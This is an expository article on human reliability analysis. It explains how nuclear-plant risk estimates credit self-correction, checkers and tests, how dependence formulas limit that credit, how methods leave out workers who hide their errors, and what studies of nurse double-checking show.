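# Credit for recovery and checking in reliability estimates when the person or system that errs hides the error

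## What do reliability estimates assume about errors that are caught?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for identifying the ways people can fail in a hazardous system and estimating the probability of each failure. Analysts first developed it for nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants, and now also apply it to oil production, air traffic control and cars. They estimate how often people make a given mistake, then lower that estimate because some errors will be found and corrected in time. People notice their own slips, colleagues check each other, and operators test equipment before they rely on it. This allowance can be large, and it rests partly on the assumption that the person who made the error hasn't hidden it.

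A technician closes a valve in a standby cooling line to service a pump, then forgets to reopen it. Because the line is on standby, nothing in the plant changes. Later a second person uses a checklist to confirm the valve positions, and some days after that the operators run the pump to see whether water flows. The closed valve does harm only if the technician, the checker and the test all fail to catch it and the plant then needs the water.

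Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe an almost identical case in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the public draft of what became the field's standard handbook. In the case, taken from the US government's 1975 reactor safety study, WASH-1400, an operator might forget to reopen a valve after the monthly flush of an emergency injection system. The figure for that valve is the probability of an unrecovered error, meaning that the operator forgets and nobody corrects the mistake.

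### From the valve to a number

The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that someone does a task wrongly or leaves it undone on a given opportunity. Ideally, analysts calculate it by dividing the number of errors of a given type by the number of opportunities to make them. If technicians failed to reopen such valves 3 times in 300 jobs, the HEP would be 0.01. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

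Good counts are scarce, though. Swain and Guttmann say that most of the HEPs in their draft are extrapolations from related tasks or their best judgment. In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) still gives the lack of validated models and data as a reason why realistic HRA is hard.

To get from the HEP to the probability of an error that survives, the analyst draws an event tree. The tree starts at some convenient point in the procedure and runs forward in time, splitting at each step into a limb for success and a limb for failure. The probabilities at each split add up to 1, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of the whole path. For the valve, the tree splits on whether the technician reopens it. The failure limb splits again on whether she notices and goes back, then on whether the checker finds the valve closed, then on whether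 the test reveals it. The path that fails every time is the unrecovered error:

P(unrecovered error) = HEP × P(she does not correct it) × P(the checker misses it) × P(the test misses it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the HEP is 0.01, the technician corrects half of her errors herself, the checker misses one in five of the rest, and the test misses one in ten of those still uncorrected. The probability that an error occurs and remains uncorrected is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The technician still forgets the valve just as often, so the hundredfold improvement comes entirely from recovery, which in HRA means detecting and correcting an error before it causes harm. The checker contributes a factor of five. This is the checking credit, which analysts set from tables of checker performance and formulas for dependence.

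Dependence is the degree to which one failure changes the probability of the next. Because of dependence, every factor after the HEP has to be conditional on what has already gone wrong. Swain and Guttmann describe two valves side by side, either of which is enough to make the system work. In their example, an operator who forgets one valve is certain to forget the other, so if the chance of forgetting one is 0.01, the chance of forgetting both is also 0.01. An analyst who treated the two as independent would get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is a hundred times too low.

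### Three routes to recovery

Self-correction is the quickest form of recovery. In Swain and Guttmann's example, an operator moves the wrong switch, realizes it at once and puts the switch back before anything happens. Self-correction requires the operator to notice the error and then act on it, and an analyst who credits it assumes both.

Of the ways an error can be caught, a check by another person is the one that most procedures add on purpose. In the handbook's example, a companion checking a calibration technician's work catches her error. The value of such a check depends on what the checker looks at. Trying the valve's handwheel gives him evidence that the technician did not produce, while reading her signature on the work sheet gives him little more than her own account of the job.

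Tests and alarms can reveal an error that both people missed, provided the test checks the right part. A pump test that sends water through a bypass line will succeed even with the valve shut. Instruments have the same weakness. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes a valve-position light at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. The light responded to the signal sent to the valve, regardless of the valve's actual position. Operators who trusted the light could therefore be wrong about the valve even though nobody had falsified anything.

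Forester and colleagues class both the light and a maintenance lapse at the same plant as latent errors, which have no immediate effect and matter only when something else goes wrong. In the maintenance lapse, personnel had disabled standby pumps, which were then unavailable when the plant needed cooling water. The forgotten valve is also a latent error. Swain and Guttmann point out that such equipment stays unavailable until someone discovers the fault or it causes some other visible change in the plant. A check or test therefore helps even when it comes late, because it shortens the time during which the plant is exposed.

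Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the same structure. For errors that people make before an accident begins, the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) lists testing, independent verification, scheduled checks and compelling signals as examples of recovery factors. Analysts may count several of them for one error if they also consider the dependence between them. If signals, signs or checks help ensure that workers reliably restore the equipment, analysts may leave the error out of the model entirely, though generally not when one action affects several redundant pieces of equipment at once. Nobody then estimates the probability that a check will miss the error. This gives the check the most credit possible, which is easy to overlook because it is not recorded as a number.

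### Where the practice came from

Most of this apparatus goes back to Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico, who began in the 1950s by estimating how much human error contributed to failures of nuclear weapons. In 1962 Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a Human Factors Society symposium. Boring, drawing on interviews with Swain, reports that the group collected performance data through the 1960s, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. Swain discussed nuclear power applications with the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen in 1969 and had worked them out in WASH-1400 by 1975. The final handbook, NUREG/CR-1278, appeared in 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident, and became central to plant safety assurance. Boring cites a 2009 review that identified 39 methods of human reliability analysis, and lists recovery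 among the features of THERP that later methods kept.

HRA estimates feed into probabilistic risk assessment, which combines human and equipment failures into an overall estimate of risk. According to the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, its staff use such assessments to review licence amendment requests and to evaluate operational events and inspection findings. A recovery factor that gives too much credit can therefore make a proposed change to a plant look safer than it is, or an inspection finding look less serious.

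### Concealment, misreporting and non-reporting

Every route to recovery can fail for ordinary reasons, such as haste or a badly designed checklist. It can also fail because nobody reports the error truthfully.

Concealment means knowingly hiding an error, by silence, a false record or altered evidence. A technician who remembers on the drive home that she left the valve closed, and decides not to tell anyone, is concealing the error. Misreporting means giving an inaccurate account of the work, whether or not the person knows it is inaccurate. A technician who signs "valve open" because she is mistakenly sure she opened it has misreported. Non-reporting means failing to report an error for any reason, including not noticing it. The terms overlap, as a few versions of the valve job show.

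| What the technician does | Concealment | Misreporting | Non-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never notices; the work sheet has no line for the valve | no | no | yes |
| Never notices; signs that the valve is open | no | yes | yes |
| Notices and says nothing; the sheet has no line for the valve | yes | no | yes |
| Notices; signs that the valve is open | yes | yes | yes |
| Notices and reports it, but writes down the wrong valve number | no | yes | no |

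A person cannot knowingly conceal an error she has not noticed. A count of unreported errors therefore does not measure dishonesty, since it may include many that nobody noticed. The errors she has noticed, and so could hide, are also the ones an analyst would otherwise expect her to correct. If nobody notices an error on the day, she can still remember it a week later and hide it, or the checker can find it and keep quiet to protect her.

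### What the exclusion of malevolent acts leaves open

Swain and Guttmann's handbook covers errors by "people who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail in this intent". It "does not deal with malevolent behavior", which they describe as "deliberate behavior calculated to produce a harmful effect". NRC staff studied deliberate insiders separately, as a security problem. In *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders*, Mullen, Davidson and Jones set out to determine the characteristics of potential insider adversaries and examine where security systems were vulnerable to them.

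Human reliability analysis covers some deliberate acts as well as accidental ones, however. Swain and Guttmann count "intentional errors" as human error, meaning acts that the operator believes to be correct or better than the prescribed method. One of their examples is an operator who knowingly breaks the rules by loosening the tolerances on equipment, because management has harshly penalized staff for shutting the reactor down unnecessarily.

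Later NRC documents do little to change this boundary. The scope section of the 2005 NRC guidance sets its limits by the type of plant, its operating state and the kind of event that starts an accident, and does not mention deliberate acts. The NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021) has analysts describe the context of an action using twenty factors, including training, mental fatigue, time pressure, and team and organization factors. A motive to hide a mistake is not one of the twenty, although an analyst could perhaps include some of its effect under the organization factors.

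Suppose the technician remembers the valve an hour after signing the sheet, but going back would mean explaining the signature. When the checker arrives, she tells him that she has just looked at that valve herself, and he ticks it off. Forgetting the valve was an honest error, clearly within the handbook's scope. Her statement to the checker is harder to classify. It was deliberate, but it is not malevolence as Swain and Guttmann define it, because she did not calculate it to produce a harmful effect. She wants to avoid trouble and expects that nobody will need the water before the next test. It is also not an intentional error in their sense, because she does not believe that what she said was correct or a better way of working.

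It might count as an "extraneous act", their category for doing something that should not have been done. But they call extraneous acts the weak link in HRA because nobody can anticipate all the undesirable ones, and they say the best an analyst can often do is give a very broad range of probabilities.

Swain and Guttmann did want analysts to look for the causes of error in procedures, equipment and management before blaming individuals. They warned that assuming people always do as they are told produces estimates that are too optimistic, and they noted that an operator may wish to deceive the analyst who interviews him. These cautions would lead a careful analyst to ask why the technician was afraid to admit the error, but they don't provide a probability for the checker's limb of the tree once the technician has told the checker that the valve is open.

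## How is the size of the checking credit set?

Analysts set the failure probability on the checker's branch of the tree by looking up how often that kind of checker misses another person's error, then raising the figure if the two people are likely to fail together. Methods after THERP mostly simplify one of these steps.

### From a table entry to a conditional probability

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an NRC training course (Kelly and Boring, 2009), describes how an analyst applies THERP. The analyst breaks the job into subtasks and finds the handbook entry that best fits each one, which gives the nominal human error probability (HEP). The analyst multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 10 for stress, type of task and experience to get the basic HEP, then adjusts the basic HEP for earlier failures to get the conditional HEP. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities of the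 paths that end in failure, and repeats the calculation with other reasonable assumptions to see how much the result changes.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, the companion manual to the handbook, apply all these steps to one reading. In an emergency, an operator has to read the reactor coolant pressure off a chart recorder. The nominal HEP for such a reading is 0.006. Stress multiplies it by 5, because the operator has to keep watching the value while doing other things, so the basic HEP is 0.03. A second operator is in the room, but he is on the telephone directing a third man and mostly trusts his colleague to get the readings right. Bell and Swain judge that he will catch about half of the errors, and the formula for that level of dependence gives him a 0.515 chance of missing this one. The probability that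 the first operator misreads the pressure and the second misses the error is therefore 0.03 × 0.515 = 0.01545, so the credit for a second qualified operator is a reduction by a factor of slightly less than two.

### How often a checker misses an error

When someone has the specific job of checking, the analyst starts from a table of checker performance. The main entries in the final 1983 edition of the handbook are these:

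| Kind of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check using written materials, such as comparing valve positions with a list | 0.1 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that takes active work, such as making a special measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by a second checker, or by the person reading out the procedure in a two-person team | 0.5 |
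| Check of equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 |

Each entry is the probability that a check misses an error that is present. None of the conditions covers an error that the first person has disguised, so every entry is a value of q, the miss probability for an error that isn't hidden. Much of the spread comes from what the checker does. A checker who takes a measurement misses a tenth as many errors as one who goes down a list.

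Bell and Swain use the 0.05 entry in an exercise about an emergency diesel generator. The operator should leave the generator set to start automatically after a monthly test, and Bell and Swain estimate a probability of about 0.009 that he leaves it in manual. More than half of this comes from operators who follow the written procedure but do not tick off the steps properly as they go. Bell and Swain expect this half the time, unless the analyst knows that the plant is better or worse than usual. THERP thus already allows for checklists that do not faithfully record the work, but treats them as the result of sloppiness.

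They then add a second operator, whom the supervisor sends to look at the switch. This check can fail in three ways. The supervisor may forget to send him (0.01), he may forget to go (0.001), or he may look at the switch and not notice that it is wrong (0.05). Allowing for the order of events, the whole check fails with probability 0.06:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.06

The probability that the generator is left in the wrong state is now 0.009 × 0.06 = 0.00054, and the checking credit is about 17. Bell and Swain warn that a checker does not ordinarily bring so large an improvement. This checker has a direct spoken order to look at a single switch. Even so, they regard 0.05 as a high miss probability for such a simple job, and attribute it to the checker expecting the switch to be in the right position and so tending to see it there.

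The credit is also less certain than the figure of 17 suggests. The handbook gives each entry an error factor, and dividing the entry by this factor gives a lower bound, while multiplying gives an upper bound. For the 0.05 entry, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.25, which give credits of about 48 and about 4 in the same calculation. The routine-check value of 0.1 would give a credit of 9. Bell and Swain say that the bounds are subjective judgments, not statistical confidence limits.

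Some apparent checks get no credit. In another of Bell and Swain's exercises, an operator tests a high-pressure injection pump, restores its valves and hands the signed form to the shift supervisor. The supervisor notes the flow rate and confirms that the operator has signed. They give no credit for this because the supervisor has learned only what is on the form. They add that some plants wrongly count such a sign-off as verification of the test.

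A further exercise shows how much credit an indicator can add. A worker fails to restore a valve after maintenance with probability 0.001. Lights in the control room show whether the valve is open or closed, and an operator checks the panel against a checklist at the start of every shift. Bell and Swain's figures put the chance that this inspection misses the error at about 1 in 87, which leaves an unrecovered error probability of roughly 0.00001. Without the lights, the plant depends on people walking round to inspect the equipment. They have a 0.05 probability of not finding the valve within 30 days, and even if they find it, the equipment may have been unavailable for weeks. The walk-round estimate assumes that the three inspectors who take turns on each shift are independent.

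### The five levels of dependence

In the diesel exercise, Bell and Swain assume zero dependence between the operator and the checker. Where that assumption is too generous, the analyst picks a higher level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann treat dependence as a continuum and mark five points on it. Their formulas start with N, the basic probability that a checker would miss an error if nothing linked him to the first person, and convert it into the probability that he misses it given the link.

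| Level of dependence | Conditional probability of failure | N = 0.1 | N = 0.01 | Highest possible credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 | no ceiling |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.151 | 7 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The formula for low dependence can be written as 1/20 + (19/20) × N, where N is the checker's probability of failure when working independently. It is as though the checker is certain to repeat the first person's failure one time in twenty and works independently the rest of the time. The checker's failure is certain one time in seven under moderate dependence, and one time in two under high dependence.

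The last column has ceilings because a better checker lowers N but doesn't change the fixed part. At high dependence, cutting N from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the checker's miss probability only from 0.55 to 0.505. Better training or a clearer checklist will therefore do little, and a plant that wants a bigger credit has to reduce the dependence between the two people.

Bell and Swain let analysts use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for the three middle levels of dependence when N is 0.01 or less, but require the full formulas for larger values. At N = 0.1, the shortcut for low dependence would give 0.05, while the formula gives 0.145. Since 0.05 is less than N, the checker's link to the person he is checking would appear to improve his performance.

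The formulas cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely. When a failure instead makes the next less likely, the analyst has to estimate the effect directly. Kelly and Boring give the example of a failed first task that sets off a sound and makes people more careful on the second. Kelly and Boring also describe indirect dependence, in which an outside condition changes how people work together. For example, stressed operators may start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor that they would normally make themselves.

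Bell and Swain say there are no fixed rules for choosing the level of dependence, so analysts must use judgment. They advise analysts to ask first whether the two actions are unrelated (zero dependence) or one causes the other (complete dependence). If neither fits, the analyst assigns low dependence when the case is close to zero, high dependence when it is close to complete, and moderate dependence when unsure. The analyst can also estimate directly how often the second person would succeed and pick the nearest level, as in the case of the operator on the telephone. The handbook suggests high dependence between two control room operators and low to moderate dependence between them and their shift supervisor.

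An analyst who adjusts for dependence may count the same effect twice. The 0.05 in the diesel exercise already includes the checker's tendency to see what he expects, so an analyst who raises it for dependence should be able to name a further link, such as the checker having watched the job. The dependence levels rest on expert judgment, although researchers have since looked for dependence in simulator records.

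### Recovery rules in other methods

In 1987, Swain produced a shorter, less laborious version of THERP for the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP). For work done before an accident, ASEP analysts start from a single HEP of 0.03, which is 0.02 for leaving something out plus 0.01 for doing it wrong. They then look for four recovery factors. With a compelling signal in the control room, the chance that the error survives is negligible. A test after maintenance or calibration multiplies the HEP by 0.01 if it would reveal the error. A check by a second person using a written list multiplies it by 0.1, and so does a written check every shift or every day. The second-person credit also applies if the original worker goes back to check at a different time, which is generous if she has a reason to leave the error alone.

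The ASEP figure falls from 0.03 to 0.003 with one written check, or to 0.0003 with a valid test instead, which gets ten times as much credit.

The cause-based decision trees of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, describe how a control room crew might misjudge an accident in progress. Each of the eight trees covers one way of going wrong, such as skipping a step in the procedure or misreading an instrument. A separate table sets the recovery credit for each tree, covering review by the operator herself, an extra crew member, the shift technical adviser, the next shift, and the emergency response staff outside the control room.

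Some entries in that table allow no credit. If the crew went wrong because information was missing or misleading, the operator's review of her own decision gets no credit, since she would be looking at the same bad information. The credit in the table therefore depends on the cause of the error, whereas an ASEP analyst multiplies the error probability by 0.1 for a second-person check whatever the cause.

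SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses with its own plant risk models, starts from error probabilities of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight influences on performance, then adjusts for dependence with THERP's formulas. When checkers follow one another, SPAR-H also requires at least moderate dependence for the third failure in the sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. If a technician makes an error and the first checker misses it, a second checker's failure would be the third in the sequence, so credit for the second checker cannot exceed a factor of 7. Credit for a third checker cannot exceed a factor of 2.

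Adding checkers therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. THERP produces a similar result with a cruder rule, which gives a second checker a miss probability of 0.5 and allows no credit for any further checkers.

IDHEAS, the NRC's newer family of methods, uses three kinds of dependence instead of a single scale from zero to complete. The first failure may change the situation that the next person faces, the two tasks may compete for the same people or equipment, or both people may share a mistaken picture of the situation. The analyst determines which of these applies and raises the probability of the second failure accordingly. This takes more effort than picking a level, but it requires the analyst to explain how the first failure would lead to the second.

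### What the analyst has to ask

In SPAR-H, four questions settle the level of dependence:

- Is it the same crew?
- Are the two actions close together in time?
- Do they happen in the same place?
- Does the second person have any additional cues?

Dependence is rated complete when the same crew acts at nearly the same time in the same place, with or without new cues, and low when a different crew acts much later. New cues matter mainly in cases between these two. If the same crew returns to the same place after a while, new cues lower the dependence from high to moderate, so a check can reduce the estimated error probability by at most a factor of 7 instead of 2. IDHEAS analysts consider similar factors, including shared systems, timing, personnel, location and procedures.

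Crew, time and place stand in for whether the second person will form his own view of the equipment, which is harder to observe. Guidance from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which does much of the NRC's work on human reliability, deals with this more directly. Under that guidance, the quality of information breaks dependence, while misleading feedback and masked symptoms create it, so a new crew is not independent merely because it is new. If the valve indicator is wrong, it will mislead the second crew as easily as the first, however many hours have passed. A colleague standing beside the technician may be close to independent if he opens the drain and sees that no water comes out.

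None of these methods requires the analyst to consider whether the person who erred has a motive to hide the error. Bell and Swain keep the handbook's assumption that staff mean well, even when they depart from a procedure. The SPAR-H worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce cover available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and work processes. An analyst could record a punitive workplace as poor work processes and then multiply the HEP by 2 for a diagnosis or 5 for an action. This would raise the estimated probability of the original error without lowering the estimated effectiveness of the check.

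EPRI's decision trees come closest to accounting for hidden errors, because one of the eight deals with deliberate violation. The analyst considers whether the crew believes the instruction is adequate, whether following it would have bad consequences, whether there is a reasonable alternative, and whether the plant insists on word-for-word compliance. These questions concern why someone might break a rule, and don't cover what that person would say afterwards.

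Bell and Swain suggest that a 0.99 probability that everyone intends to follow plant policy would indicate reasonably good quality control. An analyst could use the remaining 1 percent to represent people who knowingly skip a check, but the manual has no equivalent figure for people who skip a check but sign that they did it.

The INL approach can most easily account for concealment, although it was not written for that purpose. A false signature counts as misleading feedback, and resetting an alarm to avoid questions counts as masking a symptom. These affect the next person in the same way as a faulty instrument, but an analyst following the guidance would still have to think of the possibility that a frightened colleague might hide an error.

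### Floors under joint probabilities

Bell and Swain advise analysts to leave recovery out of the first round of calculations. Recovery can only lower the estimate, so an accident sequence that looks unimportant without it needs no more work. For the sequences that still dominate the plant's risk, analysts add recovery factors in stages. If five are available, they might model two first, then the other three only if the sequence is still dominant.

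This saves effort, but it also leads analysts to look for recovery where they have the most reason to want a lower number. Three checks that each fail with probability 0.1, treated as independent, reduce an HEP of 0.01 to 1 in 100,000, and a fourth reduces it to 1 in a million. Kelly and Boring put exceptionally good human performance at between 1 error in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and caution that the regulatory temptation to push HEPs lower is unrealistic.

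The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should generally not go below about 0.00001, because it is hard to show that nothing links them. The link might be a bad procedure that everybody follows, or a supervisor whom nobody contradicts. This floor allows for such links without the analyst having to identify them.

Analysts disagree about how firmly to apply the floor on joint error probabilities. They can treat a low joint probability as a reason to look again for dependence they overlooked, but many people have read the floor as an absolute limit. EPRI has proposed a systematic dependence analysis and guidance on minimum values, more as a starting point for discussion than a final answer.

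A rigid floor sets the same minimum probability of 0.00001 that all the actions fail, whether one crew takes two actions in ten minutes or different crews take five over a day. It can also hide real differences between plants. Without a floor, the result depends on the analyst identifying every link between the failures, which analysts do not do. The floor seems most useful as a check on the analysis, provided that anyone who goes below it has to explain why the failures are independent. But it gives little protection against too much credit for a single weak check, because an estimate can be far too low and still be above 0.00001.

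### One calculation from start to finish

Suppose a technician services a pump and has to reopen a valve at the end. She works from a long written procedure with no boxes to tick. The nominal HEP for leaving out a step in such a procedure is 0.01. She is experienced and under normal stress, so no adjustment applies and the basic HEP is also 0.01. Nothing in the plant changes when the valve stays shut, so the analyst gives her no credit for noticing the error herself.

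Her supervisor is supposed to send a fellow technician to check the valve against a list. As in the diesel exercise, the supervisor forgets with probability 0.01 and the checker forgets with probability 0.001. The table gives 0.1 for missing the error in a routine check with written materials. The checker works on the same shift, however, and saw her at the valve earlier, so the analyst chooses moderate dependence. The 0.1 becomes (1 + 0.6)/7 = 0.229. The whole check then fails with probability

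0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.229) ≈ 0.237

Some days later, an operator from another crew runs the pump and reads the flow on a meter. If the water has to pass through the valve, the test reveals the error unless he leaves out that step (0.01) or misreads the meter (0.003), a combined probability of about 0.013. The analyst assumes zero dependence because the operator has had no contact with the other two and relies on a physical measurement.

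P(unrecovered error) = 0.01 × 0.237 × 0.013 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 33,000. Without the checker it would be about 1 in 7,700, so the checking credit is 4.2. Changing only the dependence between the technician and the checker gives these results:

| Dependence between technician and checker | Whole check fails | Checking credit | Unrecovered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.110 | 9.1 | 0.000014 |
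| Moderate | 0.237 | 4.2 | 0.000031 |
| High | 0.555 | 1.8 | 0.000072 |

All three results are above the suggested floor, so the floor would not help anyone choose between them. The analyst's judgment about two colleagues on one shift changes the answer by a factor of five.

Assumptions about the test matter even more. Suppose the plant is short of staff and the checker runs the test himself, already convinced that the valve is open. Moderate dependence would raise the probability that the test misses the error from 0.013 to 0.154, and the probability of an unrecovered error to about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. If the test water goes through a bypass line, the test gets no credit, and the probability of an unrecovered error is 0.01 × 0.237, or about 1 in 420.

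## How many errors do honest self-correction and double-checking catch?

The checker in that calculation started with a miss probability of 0.1, taken from the handbook's table. Researchers have since measured how many errors people catch. In some studies they asked people to think aloud as they worked and counted the errors those people noticed, and in others they planted errors in medicines to see whether nurses found them. Nobody was hiding these errors, so the results show how well recovery works without concealment. In the laboratory, people caught most of their own slips. In the newest trial, nurses checking alone missed about a third of the planted errors, and adding a second nurse reduced those misses by only about a third.

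### Slips, skipped steps and wrong plans

Psychologists sort errors by what went wrong. In a slip, someone means to do the right thing but does something else, such as pressing the neighbouring switch. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they carry out their plan correctly but the plan is wrong, as when a crew misdiagnoses an accident and follows the procedure for a different one. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews experiments on how often people catch their own errors of each kind.

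In 1984 Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They caught 87 percent of their execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a method. These two kinds made up 83 percent of all errors, and the participants caught 69 percent of errors overall. These figures imply that they caught roughly a quarter of the other errors, about half of which were skipped steps.

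The rates differ because each kind of error gives people different signs that something is wrong. Someone who slips knows what she meant to do and can see that she did something else. Allwood's participants spotted 64 percent of execution errors suddenly and directly in this way. Someone who uses a wrong method sees no such mismatch, because the action fits her plan. Participants recognized only 23 percent of method errors directly and found another 26 percent because a result looked odd. A skipped step may produce neither a mismatch nor an odd result. The technician's closed valve is an error of this kind, which supports the analyst's decision to give her no credit for noticing it.

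Rizzo and colleagues found a less regular pattern in a 1987 study of 16 people using a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 (86 percent). In one set of tasks, they missed 16 percent of slips and lapses and 18 percent of knowledge-based mistakes, which people make when they have to work out an unfamiliar problem. In the other set, they missed 5 percent of slips and lapses and 32 percent of knowledge-based mistakes. Knowledge-based mistakes are therefore not always much harder to catch than slips. The difference probably depends on how soon the task gives a result that contradicts the person's mistaken idea.

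In a nuclear emergency that can take a long time. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book by David Woods and colleagues, describes an earlier synthesis of studies of simulated and real emergencies. When a crew had misjudged the state of the plant, newly arrived colleagues were mostly the ones who corrected the mistake. This may be because people tend to carry on once the evidence partly matches what they expect, without looking for evidence against it, as 36 marine engineers did in a simulated supertanker control room in a study Alexander also reviews. EPRI's refusal to credit self-review after misleading information fits these findings.

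The psychologist James Reason predicted in *Human Error* (1990) that people would catch slips and lapses quickly but often need outside help with mistakes. Alexander's analysis of pilots' incident reports supports this for slips and mistakes, but lapses were also hard to catch, and in most cases an air traffic controller had to step in. Detection rates can't be calculated from these reports because pilots seldom report a slip they corrected at once.

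### Errors that nobody notices

High detection rates in the laboratory don't carry over to every job. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, an observer watched nine nurses give medicines and recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses noticed. That rate implied about 51,000 errors a year, but staff had filed 36 reports. A wrong dose usually produces the same uneventful result as the right one, so nothing prompts the nurse to look again.

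Studies that rely on people's own accounts miss errors that nobody noticed. Sellen had 75 people report their everyday errors and how they discovered them. Another person had to intervene in only 15.6 percent of cases, but that figure excludes unnoticed errors.

Incident reports have the opposite bias. *Behind Human Error* cites Jens Rasmussen's point that the error frequencies in such reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time. An analyst who takes a human error probability from incident reports and then multiplies it by a recovery factor therefore credits recovery twice.

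### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often use second-person checks. Before one nurse gives a high-risk medicine, a second checks details such as the patient, the drug and the dose.

Evidence that double-checking works was thin for a long time. Alsulami (2012) found 16 articles on it, of which three were quantitative and one was a randomised trial in a clinical setting. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. Koyama and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient, but PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, which supports double checks, counts both good-quality studies of effectiveness as positive.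 One of those two was a simulation trial.

That trial's results differed greatly between its two planted errors, which may explain some of the disagreement. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis. One error was a vial of the wrong drug or strength, and the other was a dose that did not match the patient's weight. With a single check, 54 percent of pairs caught the wrong vial and 9 percent caught the wrong dose. With a double check, 100 percent caught the vial and 33 percent caught the dose. The groups were small (33 percent is seven of 21 pairs), and NursingCenter (2019) reports that the dose difference was not statistically significant.

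In this trial, a pair of nurses had a miss probability of zero for the wrong vial and 0.67 for the wrong dose. The wrong vial was the more straightforward error, since to catch the wrong dose, a nurse had to think of redoing the calculation.

Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, ran the first trial to test whether truly independent checks catch more errors. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 two-hour simulations, in which the medicines gave 640 opportunities to detect an error. Each pair worked under both conditions in random order. In the independent condition, each nurse checked the drug, dose and other details separately.

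Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors and independent pairs caught 77.7 percent, so the probabilities of missing an error were 0.337 and 0.223. The second nurse therefore reduced the number of missed errors by a factor of 1.5. After adjustment, the pairs caught 11 percent more errors, with a confidence interval from 1 to 21 percent. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older hospital comparison with a similar ratio of 1.4, based on 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks.

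The trial also gives a rough measure of dependence. If two nurses missed errors independently, a pair would miss 0.337 × 0.337 = 0.114 of them, about half the 0.223 that pairs actually missed. The actual figure implies that when the first nurse missed an error, the second also missed it about two times in three (0.223 / 0.337 = 0.66). THERP's formula for high dependence gives almost the same result, (1 + 0.337)/2 = 0.67, even though the nurses had checked separately, as the protocol required.

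Part of the explanation is that some errors are hard for everyone to avoid. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), distinguishes errors caused by a person's own momentary lapse from those caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A colleague will rarely repeat the first kind, but she may misread the same label in the same way. Pfeiffer (2020) makes the same argument about noise and other disturbances that affect both people.

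Social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it, also played a part. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article arguing against mandatory double checks, says that nurses in general were 10 percent less likely to detect an error when working in a pair. If each nurse in a pair therefore missed about 40 percent of errors, independence would predict a probability of 0.16 that both miss the same error. The observed 0.22 would then put the dependence between moderate and high, and loafing would account for the rest of the shortfall.

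Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent in independent pairs, so pairing cut their misses by about half. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0 percent alone and 67.0 percent in pairs, a difference well within chance. If pairs really did do worse than one person, THERP's scale could not represent it, because its formulas keep the first person's performance fixed. Even the assumption of complete dependence is too optimistic if the first checker is less careful because a second check will follow.

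Konwinski, Steenland, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied a unit that stopped requiring independent double checks by a second nurse. According to Westbrook, errors, length of stay and deaths did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. This result reflects the checks as the unit's nurses actually did them, and may not reveal much about checks done properly. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year programme in Britain that plans to test replacing double checks with a single safe check.

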